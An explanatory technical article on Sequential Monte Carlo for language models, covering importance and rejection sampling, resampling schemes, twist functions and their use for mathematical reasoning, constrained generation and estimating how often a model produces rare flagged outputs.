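# Sequential Monte Carlo as a test-time scaling method for large language models in mathematical reasoning and safety

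## Why treat a language model's answer as a sampling problem?

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a family of statistical algorithms for drawing random samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. It builds the samples in stages. After each stage it scores the unfinished samples, drops poor ones and copies good ones. Since 2023 researchers have used it on large language models, where the unfinished samples are partial answers to one prompt. They have used it mainly to get better answers to mathematical problems and to find, measure and reduce harmful outputs that a model produces only rarely.

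A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The computer draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the procedure until it draws a token that marks the end. This is autoregressive generation. The probability of a complete output s is the product of the probabilities of the single draws:

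p0(s) = p0(s₁) × p0(s₂ | s₁) × p0(s₃ | s₁s₂) × …

Here p0 is the base model, the language model with its ordinary output distribution. Each token is a random draw, so the model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

Test-time scaling means using more computation on a question after training, in the hope of a better answer. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, distinguish four families of methods: sampling many answers in parallel, searching a tree of partial answers, revising an answer over several turns, and using models that write out long chains of reasoning. Developers also combine these methods. For example, Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, uses both long reasoning and parallel sampling. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier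 LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports gains for frontier models on all seven of its benchmarks. But the gains were much smaller on three of them, one on health and two on software engineering, and the value of parallel sampling depended strongly on the task and the budget.

### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest parallel method is majority voting, which draws N complete answers independently and returns the most common final answer. It needs no second model, but it works only where a program can check whether two answers agree, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays. Best-of-N also draws N complete answers but keeps the one with the highest score. The score can come from a program, such as a proof checker, or from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict quality. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores only complete solutions. A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps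 of a solution, so it can also score an unfinished one. To rank whole solutions with a PRM, users typically multiply the step scores or take the lowest. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total.

These rules can disagree. Suppose that of six solutions to a problem, three give the answer 12 and score 0.2 each, two give 15 and score 0.6 and 0.7, and one gives 20 and scores 0.9. Majority voting returns 12, best-of-N returns 20, and weighted voting returns 15.

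All three evaluate a solution only once it is complete. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that this wastes a lot of computation on solutions that are already clearly wrong. As a rough illustration, suppose a solution has ten steps, each step is right with probability 0.8, and no later step can repair an error. Then about 11 per cent of solutions are right, and on average more than five of the ten steps come after the first mistake. With thirty steps, about one solution in 800 is right.

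Drawing more answers helps only up to a point. The chance that at least one of N answers is right rises steadily with N, but a scorer still has to pick it out. Xia and colleagues describe how the selected answer's accuracy levels off, or even falls, when the scorer is imperfect. For problems that the base model rarely solves, each further success often takes exponentially more computation (*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, 2026).

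Beam search intervenes earlier. In the version that *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes, it keeps N partial solutions, generates several possible next steps for each, scores the results with a PRM and retains the top N. But PRMs make mistakes. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) shows a real case in which a PRM scored the first step of a correct solution lower than the first step of a wrong one. Beam search would have discarded the correct solution and could not have recovered it. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found no strategy that was universally best.

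### The distribution one would like to sample from

Instead of asking which answer to pick, one can ask what distribution the answers ought to come from. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write it as

σ(s) = p0(s) φ(s) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(s) φ(s), summed over all outputs s.

The potential φ assigns a non-negative score to each complete output. It raises the probability of some outputs and lowers that of others, and the normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one again. The result, σ, is the target distribution.

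For mathematics, φ(s) is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The target is then the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. At test time the correct answer is unknown, so a reward model's score has to replace φ. Even a perfect sampler would therefore inherit the reward model's errors.

For human preference, the usual choice is φ(s) = exp(βr(s)), where r is a reward that reflects people's judgements and β sets how much the reward counts. With β = 1, two extra points of reward multiply an output's weight by about 7.4. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that this exponential form of distribution maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Developers often use the same objective when they fine-tune a model on human feedback.

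For harmful text, φ(s) can be 1 when a classifier flags the output and 0 otherwise. Sampling from σ then yields flagged outputs, and Z is the probability that the model produces one in response to the prompt. For safety work, that probability may matter as much as the examples.

Writing the target down is easy. Sampling from it one token at a time is not. If x is the text so far and v a possible next token, then

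σ(v | x) = p0(v | x) × E[φ | xv] / E[φ | x],

where E[φ | x] is the average potential of all the ways in which the base model might complete x. The first factor costs one run of the model. The averages are sums over every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of just twenty tokens.

Suppose, for example, that the base model starts a solution with algebra 90 per cent of the time and with a diagram 10 per cent of the time, and that algebra leads to a correct answer 10 per cent of the time and a diagram 90 per cent. The probability of a correct answer is then Z = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and half of the correct solutions start with each method. A sampler targeting σ must therefore choose the diagram five times as often as the base model does, before there is any answer to check.

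Methods that look only at the next token can choose one that leaves hardly any natural way to continue. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model must continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Forbidding every token that breaks this rule produced fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", which are within the limit but have hardly any natural continuation that stays within it.

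*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why it is hard to train the model to follow σ directly. A model can easily learn to produce one valid output every time, but spreading its probability over all the valid outputs in the base model's proportions requires coordination at every point where the text can branch. In some cases, autoregressive models provably cannot do this.

### Rejection sampling and importance sampling

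Statisticians have two standard tools for a distribution that they can evaluate up to a constant but cannot sample from directly. Both draw samples from an easier distribution, the proposal q, and then correct for the difference between the two distributions.

Rejection sampling needs a number M that is at least as large as p0(s)φ(s)/q(s) for every output. It draws s from q and accepts it with probability

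p0(s) φ(s) / (M q(s)).

The accepted outputs follow σ exactly. If the base model is the proposal and φ is 0 or 1, then M = 1 and the procedure is to generate until an output passes. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is about nine for the ten-step solutions above and about 800 for the thirty-step ones. Zhao and colleagues found that it could take hundreds of thousands in one of their experiments on toxic stories. For φ = exp(βr), a good M is usually unknown. An approximate version fixes the number of draws and returns an ordinary output if it accepts none of them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this version to analyse best-of-N.

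Importance sampling throws nothing away. It gives each output drawn from q an importance weight,

w(s) = p0(s) φ(s) / q(s),

and the plain average of N weights is an unbiased estimate of Z. To estimate the average of some quantity f under the target, one takes the weighted average Σ w(sᵢ) f(sᵢ) / Σ w(sᵢ). With the base model as proposal the weight is just φ(s). Feng and colleagues observe that weighted majority voting is therefore importance sampling under another name, with the reward model's score in the place of φ.

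The variance of the weights depends on how close q is to σ. If the two are identical, every weight equals Z and the variance is zero. If they differ, the mismatch at each step multiplies over the length of the text. In the example with a 0.8 chance per step, the variance divided by the square of the mean weight is 1/Z − 1, which is about 8 for ten steps and about 807 for thirty. Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019) state in their statistical tutorial, *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, that the variance usually grows exponentially with the number of steps. Soon one sample carries almost all the weight. In their illustration with five samples, this happens within six steps.

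*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) argues that weighting complete strings is a poor fit for language models, because they generate text sequentially. SMC instead computes weights during generation and uses them to decide which partial answers to continue.

### Two ways of missing the target

To tell how well a sampler does, one needs a measure of the gap between the distribution q that it produces and the target σ. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends on the order of the two:

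KL(q‖σ) = Σ q(s) log(q(s)/σ(s))

KL(σ‖q) = Σ σ(s) log(σ(s)/q(s))

The first penalises q for producing outputs that are improbable under the target, and the second penalises q for giving too little probability to outputs that are likely under it.

Suppose a sampler q produces only correct solutions, in the right relative proportions, but always opens with algebra. If such solutions have half the probability under σ, KL(q‖σ) is log 2, or about 0.69. KL(σ‖q) is infinite because q never produces the solutions that start with a diagram. Statisticians call the first direction mode-seeking and the second mass-covering. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this standard contrast.

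Which direction matters depends on the use. Someone looking for harmful outputs wants coverage, since they would miss any kind of harm that the sampler never produces. In mathematics, one correct solution is enough. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions as penalties when training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for mathematical reasoning. The mode-seeking penalty worked better, probably because the other kept the outputs more varied than was useful.

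There are two reasons to sample from σ rather than search for its single most probable output. First, the most probable output can be a poor one. Lew and colleagues found that a wide search for the most likely continuation of "The Fed says" under LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, returned the single word "no". Its probability was only about 1 in 125,000. Longer continuations were far more probable taken together, but their probability was spread over a huge number of variants. Second, the PRM is unreliable. A sampler favours partial answers with high scores but keeps some with lower ones, so one bad score need not ruin the result. How much this helps in practice has to be tested by experiment.

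### From robots to language models

Naesseth and colleagues trace SMC to sequential importance sampling, which Handschin and Mayne described in 1969, and to a resampling method that Rubin published in 1987. The modern algorithm appeared in 1992 and 1993 in papers by Stewart and McCarty, by Gordon and colleagues, and by Kitagawa. It first became known as the particle filter and was used to track a hidden state from noisy measurements.

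Roboticists adopted sequential Monte Carlo to estimate where a robot is. Each particle is a guess at the robot's position and heading. The method shifts the guesses as the robot moves and makes more copies of those that explain each new sensor reading well. In *Particle Filters in Robotics*, Thrun (2013) recounts that this solved the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which someone carries a robot to another place and gives it no data about the move, and that fifty particles were enough for Sony's football-playing Aibo robots. The method still appears in textbooks, including *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

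Thrun also records the main criticism, that the number of particles needed can grow exponentially with dimension. Resampling does not fully solve this problem, according to *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024), and a long text has very many dimensions. Text generation also differs from robotics because a robot gets a new measurement at every step, whereas the correctness of a solution often becomes clear only at the end.

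The 2023 work by Lew and colleagues on Meta's LLaMA models mostly avoided that second difficulty, because a program can check constraints such as a rule about word length before the text is finished. In April 2024, Zhao and colleagues addressed it by training twist functions, which estimate from an unfinished output how much potential its completions will have. Their models, a 33-million-parameter story generator and GPT-2 Medium, were very small even for 2024. Feng and colleagues applied the idea to mathematics with seven-billion-parameter models, and Puri and colleagues used an existing PRM for the scores instead of training a new estimator. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) gave conditions under which the method provably succeeds, and *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) extended particle methods to tasks whose answers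 no program can check.

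## How does sequential Monte Carlo work on unfinished answers?

Sequential Monte Carlo uses a language model to generate N answers to the same prompt in parallel. Each unfinished answer is a particle. At every step, the algorithm assigns each particle a weight and draws N new particles from the current set, with probability proportional to weight. Copies of the same particle then continue independently.

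Besides the base model p0, the algorithm needs a proposal q to sample the next piece of text from and a twist function ψ that scores unfinished answers. The ideal ψ is the average E[φ | x] from the previous section. In practice, ψ only estimates this average, often using a trained network.

### The loop

Zhao and colleagues set out the algorithm for language models as follows. At each step t, for all N particles:

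1. Extend: draw a token sₜ from q and append it.
2. Weight: compute the incremental weight

   wₜ = [p0(sₜ | s₁…sₜ₋₁) / q(sₜ | s₁…sₜ₋₁)] × [ψₜ(s₁…sₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(s₁…sₜ₋₁)].

3. Resample: draw N particles with replacement, each with a chance proportional to its weight, and make all the weights equal again.

At the last step T the answer is complete, so the true potential φ takes the place of ψ.

The first ratio corrects for drawing the token from q instead of the base model. The second measures how much the new token has changed the particle's score. It divides by the old score because the previous round of resampling already used that score. Without the division, a good early step would be counted again in every later round.

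The division has another effect. Multiplied over a whole answer, the second ratios cancel:

(ψ₁/ψ₀) × (ψ₂/ψ₁) × … × (φ/ψ_T₋₁) = φ, with ψ₀ = 1.

The intermediate scores therefore decide which particles survive along the way, but they leave the final target distribution unchanged.

The earlier example of algebra and diagrams, where Z = 0.18, illustrates the loop. The base model serves as the proposal and produces opening A with probability 0.9 and opening B with probability 0.1. The opening is the first step, and the rest of the solution is the second. We assume the scores are perfect, so ψ is the chance of a correct answer, which is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

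With ten particles, a typical first draw is nine A's and one B. Each A has weight 0.1 and B has weight 0.9, so the weights add up to 1.8 and B has half of the total. Resampling therefore gives five copies of B and five A's on average. This raises the expected number of correct answers from 9 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.8 to 5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.

At the second step a wrong answer gets weight 0, a correct answer that began with A gets 1/0.1 = 10, and a correct answer that began with B gets 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Of the five correct answers expected, 4.5 on average began with B, whereas only half do in the target distribution, and the larger weight for A corrects this imbalance. To return a single answer, the algorithm draws one of the ten with probability proportional to its final weight. The difference between 10 and 1.1 matters for drawing a representative sample, but a user who only wants a correct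 solution could ignore it.

All ten particles may also open with A in the first draw, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Resampling only copies existing particles, so it cannot bring B back, and the expected number of correct answers is then one. Averaged over all possible first draws, the expected number is about 4.1.

### What the proposal changes

A better proposal makes such a loss less likely. Suppose that q in the example samples each opening in proportion to p0 × ψ. This product is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B, so q chooses each opening half the time. The chance that all ten particles miss B falls from 35 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Every particle also gets the same incremental weight, 0.18, so the first round of resampling is unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for given scores, this proposal minimises the variance of the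 incremental weights.

It requires a score for every possible next token. Zhao and colleagues design their twist function so that one pass of a network yields all the scores. Scoring every option is impractical for whole reasoning steps, because a step of many tokens has far too many possible versions. Feng and colleagues therefore draw each step from the base model, which makes the first ratio in the weight equal to 1, so the weight depends only on the scores.

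The correction for the proposal can also be useful when there is little to score. For the rule against words of more than five letters, Lew and colleagues use a proposal that draws only from tokens the rule still permits. The weight is the total probability the base model gave to those tokens. Suppose a particle has written "mortg" and the base model puts 99 per cent of its probability on "age". The permitted tokens share the remaining 1 per cent, so the particle's weight falls to a hundredth and it will probably disappear at the next resampling.

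*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this correction without a quality score. Its weights contain only the ratio of a token's probability under the desired distribution to its probability under the proposal. The method is a form of speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts text for a slower one.

In 2023, Lew and colleagues also tested how much the method of drawing tokens matters. They had a LLaMA model write a sentence that had to be a likely continuation of two prompts at once, one of them "My favorite writer is probably". One version drew each token using only the first prompt and accounted for the second through the weights. The other used both prompts to draw each token. Both versions have the same target distribution, but the one that drew tokens using both prompts gave higher average estimates of log Z over ten runs per setting, and higher estimates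 went with better sentences.

### Drawing the copies

The resampling probabilities determine only the average number of copies each particle gets, which should be N × W for a particle with a share W of the total weight. Several resampling methods produce this average. If the shares are laid end to end along a line of length 1, each particle occupies a stretch as long as its share.

Multinomial resampling puts N independent random points on the line and copies each particle once for every point that lands in its stretch. In the example, B occupies half of the line, so it gets five copies on average, but in about one run in eighteen it gets two or fewer.

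Stratified resampling cuts the line into N equal parts and puts one random point in each. If B is last in the list, its stretch covers exactly five of the ten parts and it always gets five copies, but elsewhere in the list it can get four or six. Systematic resampling draws one random number and puts a point at that same position in every part, so the points are evenly spaced. Residual resampling first gives each particle as many copies as the whole-number part of N × W, then fills the remaining places at random. In the example, B gets exactly five copies.

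Douc, Cappé and Moulines (2016), in *Comparison of Resampling Schemes for Particle Filtering*, prove that stratified and residual resampling never add more variance than multinomial resampling. For systematic resampling they give a counterexample, in which two kinds of particle alternate in the list and the second kind should make up 75 per cent of the new set. The evenly spaced points fall into the same pattern in every pair, so the second kind makes up either 50 or 100 per cent of the new set, each with probability one half, and adding particles does not help. Shuffling the list beforehand removes the problem, and Douc and colleagues think such cases are probably rare. Naesseth and colleagues report that systematic resampling often does slightly better in practice. It also needs the least computation of the schemes, though the differences are negligible compared with the computation needed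 to run a language model.

### When to resample

Resampling has a cost even when it is not needed. If ten particles have equal weights, multinomial resampling keeps only about 6.5 different ones on average and fills the other places with duplicates, so it loses variety for no gain. Many implementations therefore resample only when the weights have become uneven. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

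ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals N when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. For nine A's and one B, it is 1.8² / (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) = 3.24 / 0.90 = 3.6. Naesseth and colleagues give N/2 as a common threshold for resampling. With ten particles the threshold is 5, so the algorithm would resample. When it doesn't resample, it multiplies each particle's current weight by the next incremental weight.

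The effective sample size (ESS) describes only the particles that are present. If all ten start with A, their weights are equal and the ESS is 10, the maximum, even though half of the target distribution is missing. So a high ESS doesn't prove that the sample is good, although a low one reliably indicates that a few particles dominate.

Anyone applying the method to text must also choose how many tokens to generate between checks. The mathematics is the same for one token or many. *Power-SMC* (2026), a method for sampling from the power distribution, updates the weights after every token and resamples when the ESS is low. According to *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026), Power-SMC uses systematic resampling. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* instead resamples after every fixed-length block of tokens.

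For mathematics, the natural unit is a reasoning step, because a reward model can score a finished step more easily than half an equation. Feng and colleagues use stratified resampling between steps, at most five times per solution and never during the first 50 tokens. A solution that finishes early gets an incremental weight of 1 in the remaining rounds. They generate 240 solutions per problem in batches of 40 and resample only within a batch.

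Steps differ in length, however, so the computer may have to wait for the longest one to finish before it can compare all the particles. Feng and colleagues identify this delay as a weakness and suggest using fixed-length blocks instead. Blocks keep the particles the same length, but a block can end in the middle of a step.

Copying an unfinished answer takes little computation. Lew and colleagues store the model's internal computations for every text it has already processed, so five copies of B share the work done on their common opening.

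### Why the estimate of Z is unbiased

The weights also yield an estimate of the normalising constant. One takes the mean incremental weight at each step and multiplies these means:

Ẑ = (mean of w₁) × (mean of w₂) × … × (mean of w_T).

In the example, the first mean is 1.8/10 = 0.18. After an even split, the second mean is 1 on average, because 0.5 correct answers of weight 10 and 4.5 of weight 1.1 have a total weight of 10. The product of the two means is 0.18, the true value.

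Estimates from single runs scatter around Z. If all five B's succeed and all five A's fail, the second mean is about 0.56 and the estimate is 0.10. If one of the A's also succeeds, the estimate is 0.28. But the estimate is unbiased, so its expected value equals Z exactly for any number of particles.

This is because the estimate corrects for resampling. If a particle has weight w and the mean weight is m, resampling gives it w/m copies on average. The estimate then multiplies by m, which restores the particle's expected contribution to w. Over a whole answer the scores ψ cancel, as shown above, leaving the ordinary importance sampling weight p0(s)φ(s)/q(s), whose average is Z. The scores don't have to be accurate. They only have to be positive wherever the text could still lead to an answer with positive potential, and the proposal must be able to produce every such answer.

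Even scores that are the wrong way round don't bias the estimate, though they make it less accurate. Suppose ψ is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the first draw is again nine A's and one B. The first mean weight is 0.82, and B now gets 0.12 copies on average. Under multinomial resampling, B disappears in about 88 per cent of such runs, and the estimate then averages 0.09. When exactly one copy of B survives, the estimate averages 0.82. The average over all these runs is still 0.18, but hardly any single run comes close to it.

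The product must run over all T steps. The algorithm Zhao and colleagues printed stops at T − 1, although the formula in their text includes the last step. The shorter product leaves out φ, so it estimates the sum of base probability times the last intermediate score. With the reversed scores, that estimate would average 0.82 instead of 0.18.

Resampling only when the ESS is low does not invalidate the result. *Graphical model inference* (2019) treats a skipped round as a round in which every particle has the same chance of being copied and a low-variance scheme copies each exactly once, so the same proof applies whether or not rounds are skipped. In practice, one multiplies together the weights each particle receives between two rounds of resampling, then averages the products across particles.

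### Why other estimates are biased

Most uses of the particles involve normalised weights, which are the weights divided by their sum. For example, to estimate the share of correct solutions that begin with B, one adds up the weights of the B particles and divides by the total weight of all particles. The true share is one half. The table gives both estimates after the first step, with ten particles and perfect scores.

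| Particles that draw B | Probability | Estimate of Z | Estimated share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 4 or more | 1% | 0.42 or more | 0.86 or more |
| Average over all runs | | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| True value | | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The estimate of Z is right on average because the runs with too many B's offset those with none. The estimated share is too low on average because it is a ratio of two random numbers, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. With one particle it would average 0.10, which is the base model's probability of B. With a hundred it averages about 0.49. Naesseth and colleagues state that such estimates become exact as N grows without limit. They also cite an upper bound of C/N on the KL divergence between the distribution of an answer drawn from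 the final particles and the target, where C is a constant that depends on the problem. The bound is not very informative for a particular N unless C is known, and C can be large.

Taking logarithms causes a similar bias. Researchers often report log Ẑ because Z can be extremely small, but the average of log Ẑ is never higher than log Z. If half of the runs gave 0.10 and half gave 0.26, their mean would be 0.18, but the mean of their logarithms would correspond to 0.16. Naesseth and colleagues measured the effect in a simple statistical model with 20 particles and 100 steps. The estimates were accurate when each observation depended mainly on recent steps, but they varied widely and were too low when it also depended strongly on much earlier steps. This is a concern for mathematical reasoning, where an early choice can decide the result many steps later.

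### No resampling, one particle, and beam search

Importance sampling and ordinary decoding are special cases of the algorithm. Without resampling, each particle accumulates its weights, the scores cancel, and the result is importance sampling on complete answers. Feng and colleagues note that with only one particle, resampling always returns that particle, so the algorithm amounts to ordinary decoding from the proposal.

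Resampling matters more as sequences get longer. Naesseth and colleagues tested ten particles with and without resampling in their simple model. At 10 steps, the average log-probability per step was −2.76 without resampling and −2.47 with it. At 40 steps, it was −9.86 without resampling and −2.77 with it. The model is a textbook case with an observation at every step, so mathematical solutions may not benefit as much.

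Unlike SMC, beam search always keeps the partial answers with the highest scores. This can be the better rule if the scores are perfect and the only aim is a correct answer. In the example, a beam search that kept only the best of the ten openings and continued it ten times would produce nine correct answers on average, compared with five for SMC. However, all of them would begin with B, and the search would not estimate Z.

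The comparison changes when the scores are wrong. Suppose the scorer gives B only 0.05 and each A 0.1. A beam search that keeps the best five of the ten openings always discards B. SMC with multinomial resampling keeps at least one copy of B in about 42 per cent of runs.

Making resampling less sensitive to the scores reduces both the benefit of accurate scores and the harm from faulty ones. *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) resamples after every reasoning step with probabilities proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward model's score for the partial answer, and does not divide by the previous score. Since r lies between 0 and 1, no particle can be more than about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as another. With perfect scores in the example, B would get about two copies instead of five, and the expected number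 of correct answers would be 2.6. With the faulty score of 0.05, B would survive in about 63 per cent of runs.

Lew and colleagues combine features of both methods. They extend each unfinished particle several times, then reduce the enlarged set to N without choosing any candidate twice. Candidates with large enough weights stay automatically, as in beam search. The others enter a random draw, and those selected receive a higher weight to make up for those dropped, which keeps the estimate of Z unbiased.

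## Where does the score for an unfinished answer come from?

The example of algebra and diagrams assumed a score of 0.1 for an opening that rarely leads to a correct answer and 0.9 for one that usually does. For real text, the scores can come from rules that a programmer writes to detect mistakes, a network trained to predict how an answer will end, or a model trained for another purpose.

### Scores written by hand

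Code can easily check some requirements on an unfinished answer, such as whether a word is too long or a query names a table that doesn't exist. In the software library that Lew and colleagues released in 2023, the user describes a task as a short program. Its instructions draw a token from the language model, require a condition to hold, or score a given piece of text by its probability. The library turns these instructions into a proposal and weights, then runs SMC.

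One of their tasks is to fill four gaps in a sentence that begins "To tell the truth, every". At each step, the algorithm fills one gap with a random number of tokens and appends the next fixed fragment of the sentence. It then weights the particle by the probability the base model gives that fragment after the words so far, correcting for how it drew the length. A particle whose filling makes the next fragment implausible loses weight immediately, before the sentence is complete.

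Strict rules give less information. A fragment scores 1 if some continuation could still obey the rule, however unlikely that continuation is, and 0 if none could. "Mortg", from the earlier example, scores 1.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, used hand-written checks to score code and other formal text, and sorted the checks by how much computation they need. A grammar check is usually fast enough to run on every token in the vocabulary, so it goes into the proposal, which then draws only tokens that keep the text grammatical. Running code or simulating a plan is too slow for that, so the algorithm applies such a check only to the particles it has, and multiplies each particle's weight by the ratio of the new score to the old one. If a check gives a fragment a score of zero, it must also give every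 continuation of that fragment zero.

They tested the method on four tasks, using ten particles and Llama models from 2024. The last two columns of the table show accuracy, except for the molecule task, where they show a drug-likeness index between 0 and 1.

| Task | Model | Cheap check | Costly check | Base model alone | Full SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the goal of a block-stacking plan in a planning language | Llama 3.1 8B | Grammar of the language | Simulate the plan and compare the result with the goal so far | 6.3% | 41.9% |
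| Write Python for data science | Llama 3 70B | None | Run the finished lines on a test case and look for errors | 21.3% | 40.7% |
| Turn a question into a database query | Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct | SQL grammar | Check that each column belongs to the table queried | 53.1% | 62.0% |
| Write a drug-like molecule as a string | Llama 3.1 8B | Grammar of the notation | Check that the partial molecule is valid | 0.132 | 0.577 |

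Loula and colleagues also switched off parts of the algorithm to see where the gains came from. The slower checks improved results a lot on every task except database queries, where they helped only a little, and they rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Correcting the weights for the grammar rule helped less than the checks did. Resampling helped on every task except database queries. The full algorithm did at least as well as importance sampling with 10% to 50% as many particles.

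The final weights were much more informative in some tasks than in others. The correlation between a result's weight and its quality was 0.83 for molecules but only 0.37 for Python, probably because a program can run without an error and still compute the wrong thing. In the Python task, the algorithm waited for each particle to finish a line before comparing them, since half a line of code is hard to run.

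No one can write a comparable check for a mathematical solution written in ordinary prose. The only reliable test is whether the final answer is right, which can't be checked until the solution is finished. Toxicity classifiers and reward models often score complete texts too. In these cases, the score for an unfinished answer has to be a prediction of how the finished answer will score.

### The ideal forecast

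After t tokens, the particles ought to look like the beginnings of outputs drawn from the target distribution. The target probability of a beginning x is the total target probability of all complete outputs that start with it:

σ(x) = Σ p0(xy) φ(xy) / Z = p0(x) × Σ p0(y | x) φ(xy) / Z, summed over all completions y.

With scores ψ, the particles instead follow, approximately, a distribution proportional to p0(x) ψ(x). The two agree if

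ψ*(x) = Σ p0(y | x) φ(xy).

This score is the optimal twist function, which is the average potential E[φ | x] from the earlier sections. Multiplying it by a constant changes nothing, as long as the constant is the same for all fragments of the same length.

Splitting off the first token of the completion gives a recursion:

ψ*(x) = Σ p0(v | x) ψ*(xv), summed over all next tokens v.

The score ψ* of an unfinished answer is therefore the average of the scores one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. For a complete answer, ψ* equals φ, so in principle one could work backwards from the complete answers to the empty one, whose score is Z.

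If φ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ψ*(x) is the probability that the base model will reach a correct answer from x. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, this is called the value function V of the base model. The value of a fragment depends on which model completes it. A larger model may succeed nine times in ten from a fragment where a smaller one nearly always fails.

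Perfect scores alone don't make the estimate of Z exact. The earlier example had perfect scores, but the estimate still varied from run to run because the base model sampled the openings. Zhao and colleagues prove that the weights become constant only if both the scores and the proposal match the target. A single particle would then be an exact sample, and its weights would give Z exactly.

### Rewards and soft values

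For a reward r with potential φ = exp(βr), the optimal twist is the average of exp(βr) over the completions. Taking logarithms turns it back into units of reward, Q(x) = (1/β) log ψ*(x), and the recursion becomes

Q(x) = (1/β) log Σ p0(v | x) exp(βQ(xv)).

This is a central equation of soft reinforcement learning, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Q is a soft Q-value. An ordinary Q-value estimates the future reward after a given action, and here the action is writing the last token of x. In reinforcement learning terms, the twist function corresponds to the critic, which evaluates actions, and the proposal corresponds to the actor, which chooses them.

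The soft value lies between the average reward and the highest possible one, approaching the average as β shrinks towards zero and the maximum as β grows. Suppose every completion of one fragment earns a reward of 0.5, while completions of another earn 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average is 0.5 for both, but with β = 10, the soft value is 0.5 for the first and about 0.93 for the second, and the second fragment's twist is about 74 times as large.

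So a network that predicts the average reward gives the wrong score for this target. Exponentiating its prediction would give the two fragments the same score, even though the second has a real chance of an excellent ending. Zhao and colleagues criticise controlled decoding, a 2023 method, for this kind of mismatch. It learns an average and then samples tokens in proportion to the exponential of that average. The problem does not arise when the potential is 0 or 1, because the average is then the twist.

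### Using the score to choose tokens

The score can also guide the choice of the next token, through the proposal

q(v | x) = p0(v | x) ψ(xv) / Σ p0(u | x) ψ(xu), summed over all next tokens u.

Zhao and colleagues call this the twist-induced proposal. It is the one that drew algebra and diagrams equally often in the previous section. Their proof that it minimises the variance of the next weight uses calculus, but a shorter argument gives the same result. The weight for token v is

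p0(v | x) ψ(xv) / (q(v | x) ψ(x)).

To average this weight over draws from q, we multiply it by q(v | x) and sum over the tokens. The q's cancel, so the average weight for a given fragment is the same for every proposal. The variance reaches its minimum of zero when every token's weight equals that average, and solving for q gives the formula above.

The remaining weight is the average score one token later divided by the current score. If ψ(x) was too high, the average is lower and the particle loses weight, whichever token the algorithm draws next. Particles with different fragments can still have different weights, so resampling can still be useful unless the scores satisfy the recursion exactly. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, resampling no longer made a noticeable difference once the proposal used the learned scores.

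The sum in the formula runs over the whole vocabulary, perhaps 50,000 tokens, so the network has to score them all in one pass. Zhao and colleagues compared several designs for the network. A single linear layer was too weak. A small three-layer network on top of the frozen base model generally worked well and added little computation. A separate copy of the whole model roughly doubled the time for a forward pass and was better only on some tasks.

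For a reasoning step, the same sum would run over every possible step. Two tokens already have 2.5 billion combinations, and fifty have about 10²³⁵. We can write down the optimal proposal for several tokens, but nobody can compute its denominator. The one-token version isn't a perfect substitute, because it minimises the variance of each weight separately. If the algorithm resamples only after several tokens, it needs a low variance for the product of the weights.

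That leaves two practical options for whole steps. One, chosen by Feng and colleagues, is to use the base model as the proposal and the scores (in their case the square root of the value) only for resampling. The other is to draw several candidate steps for each particle and choose among them, which considers a handful of possibilities rather than all of them.

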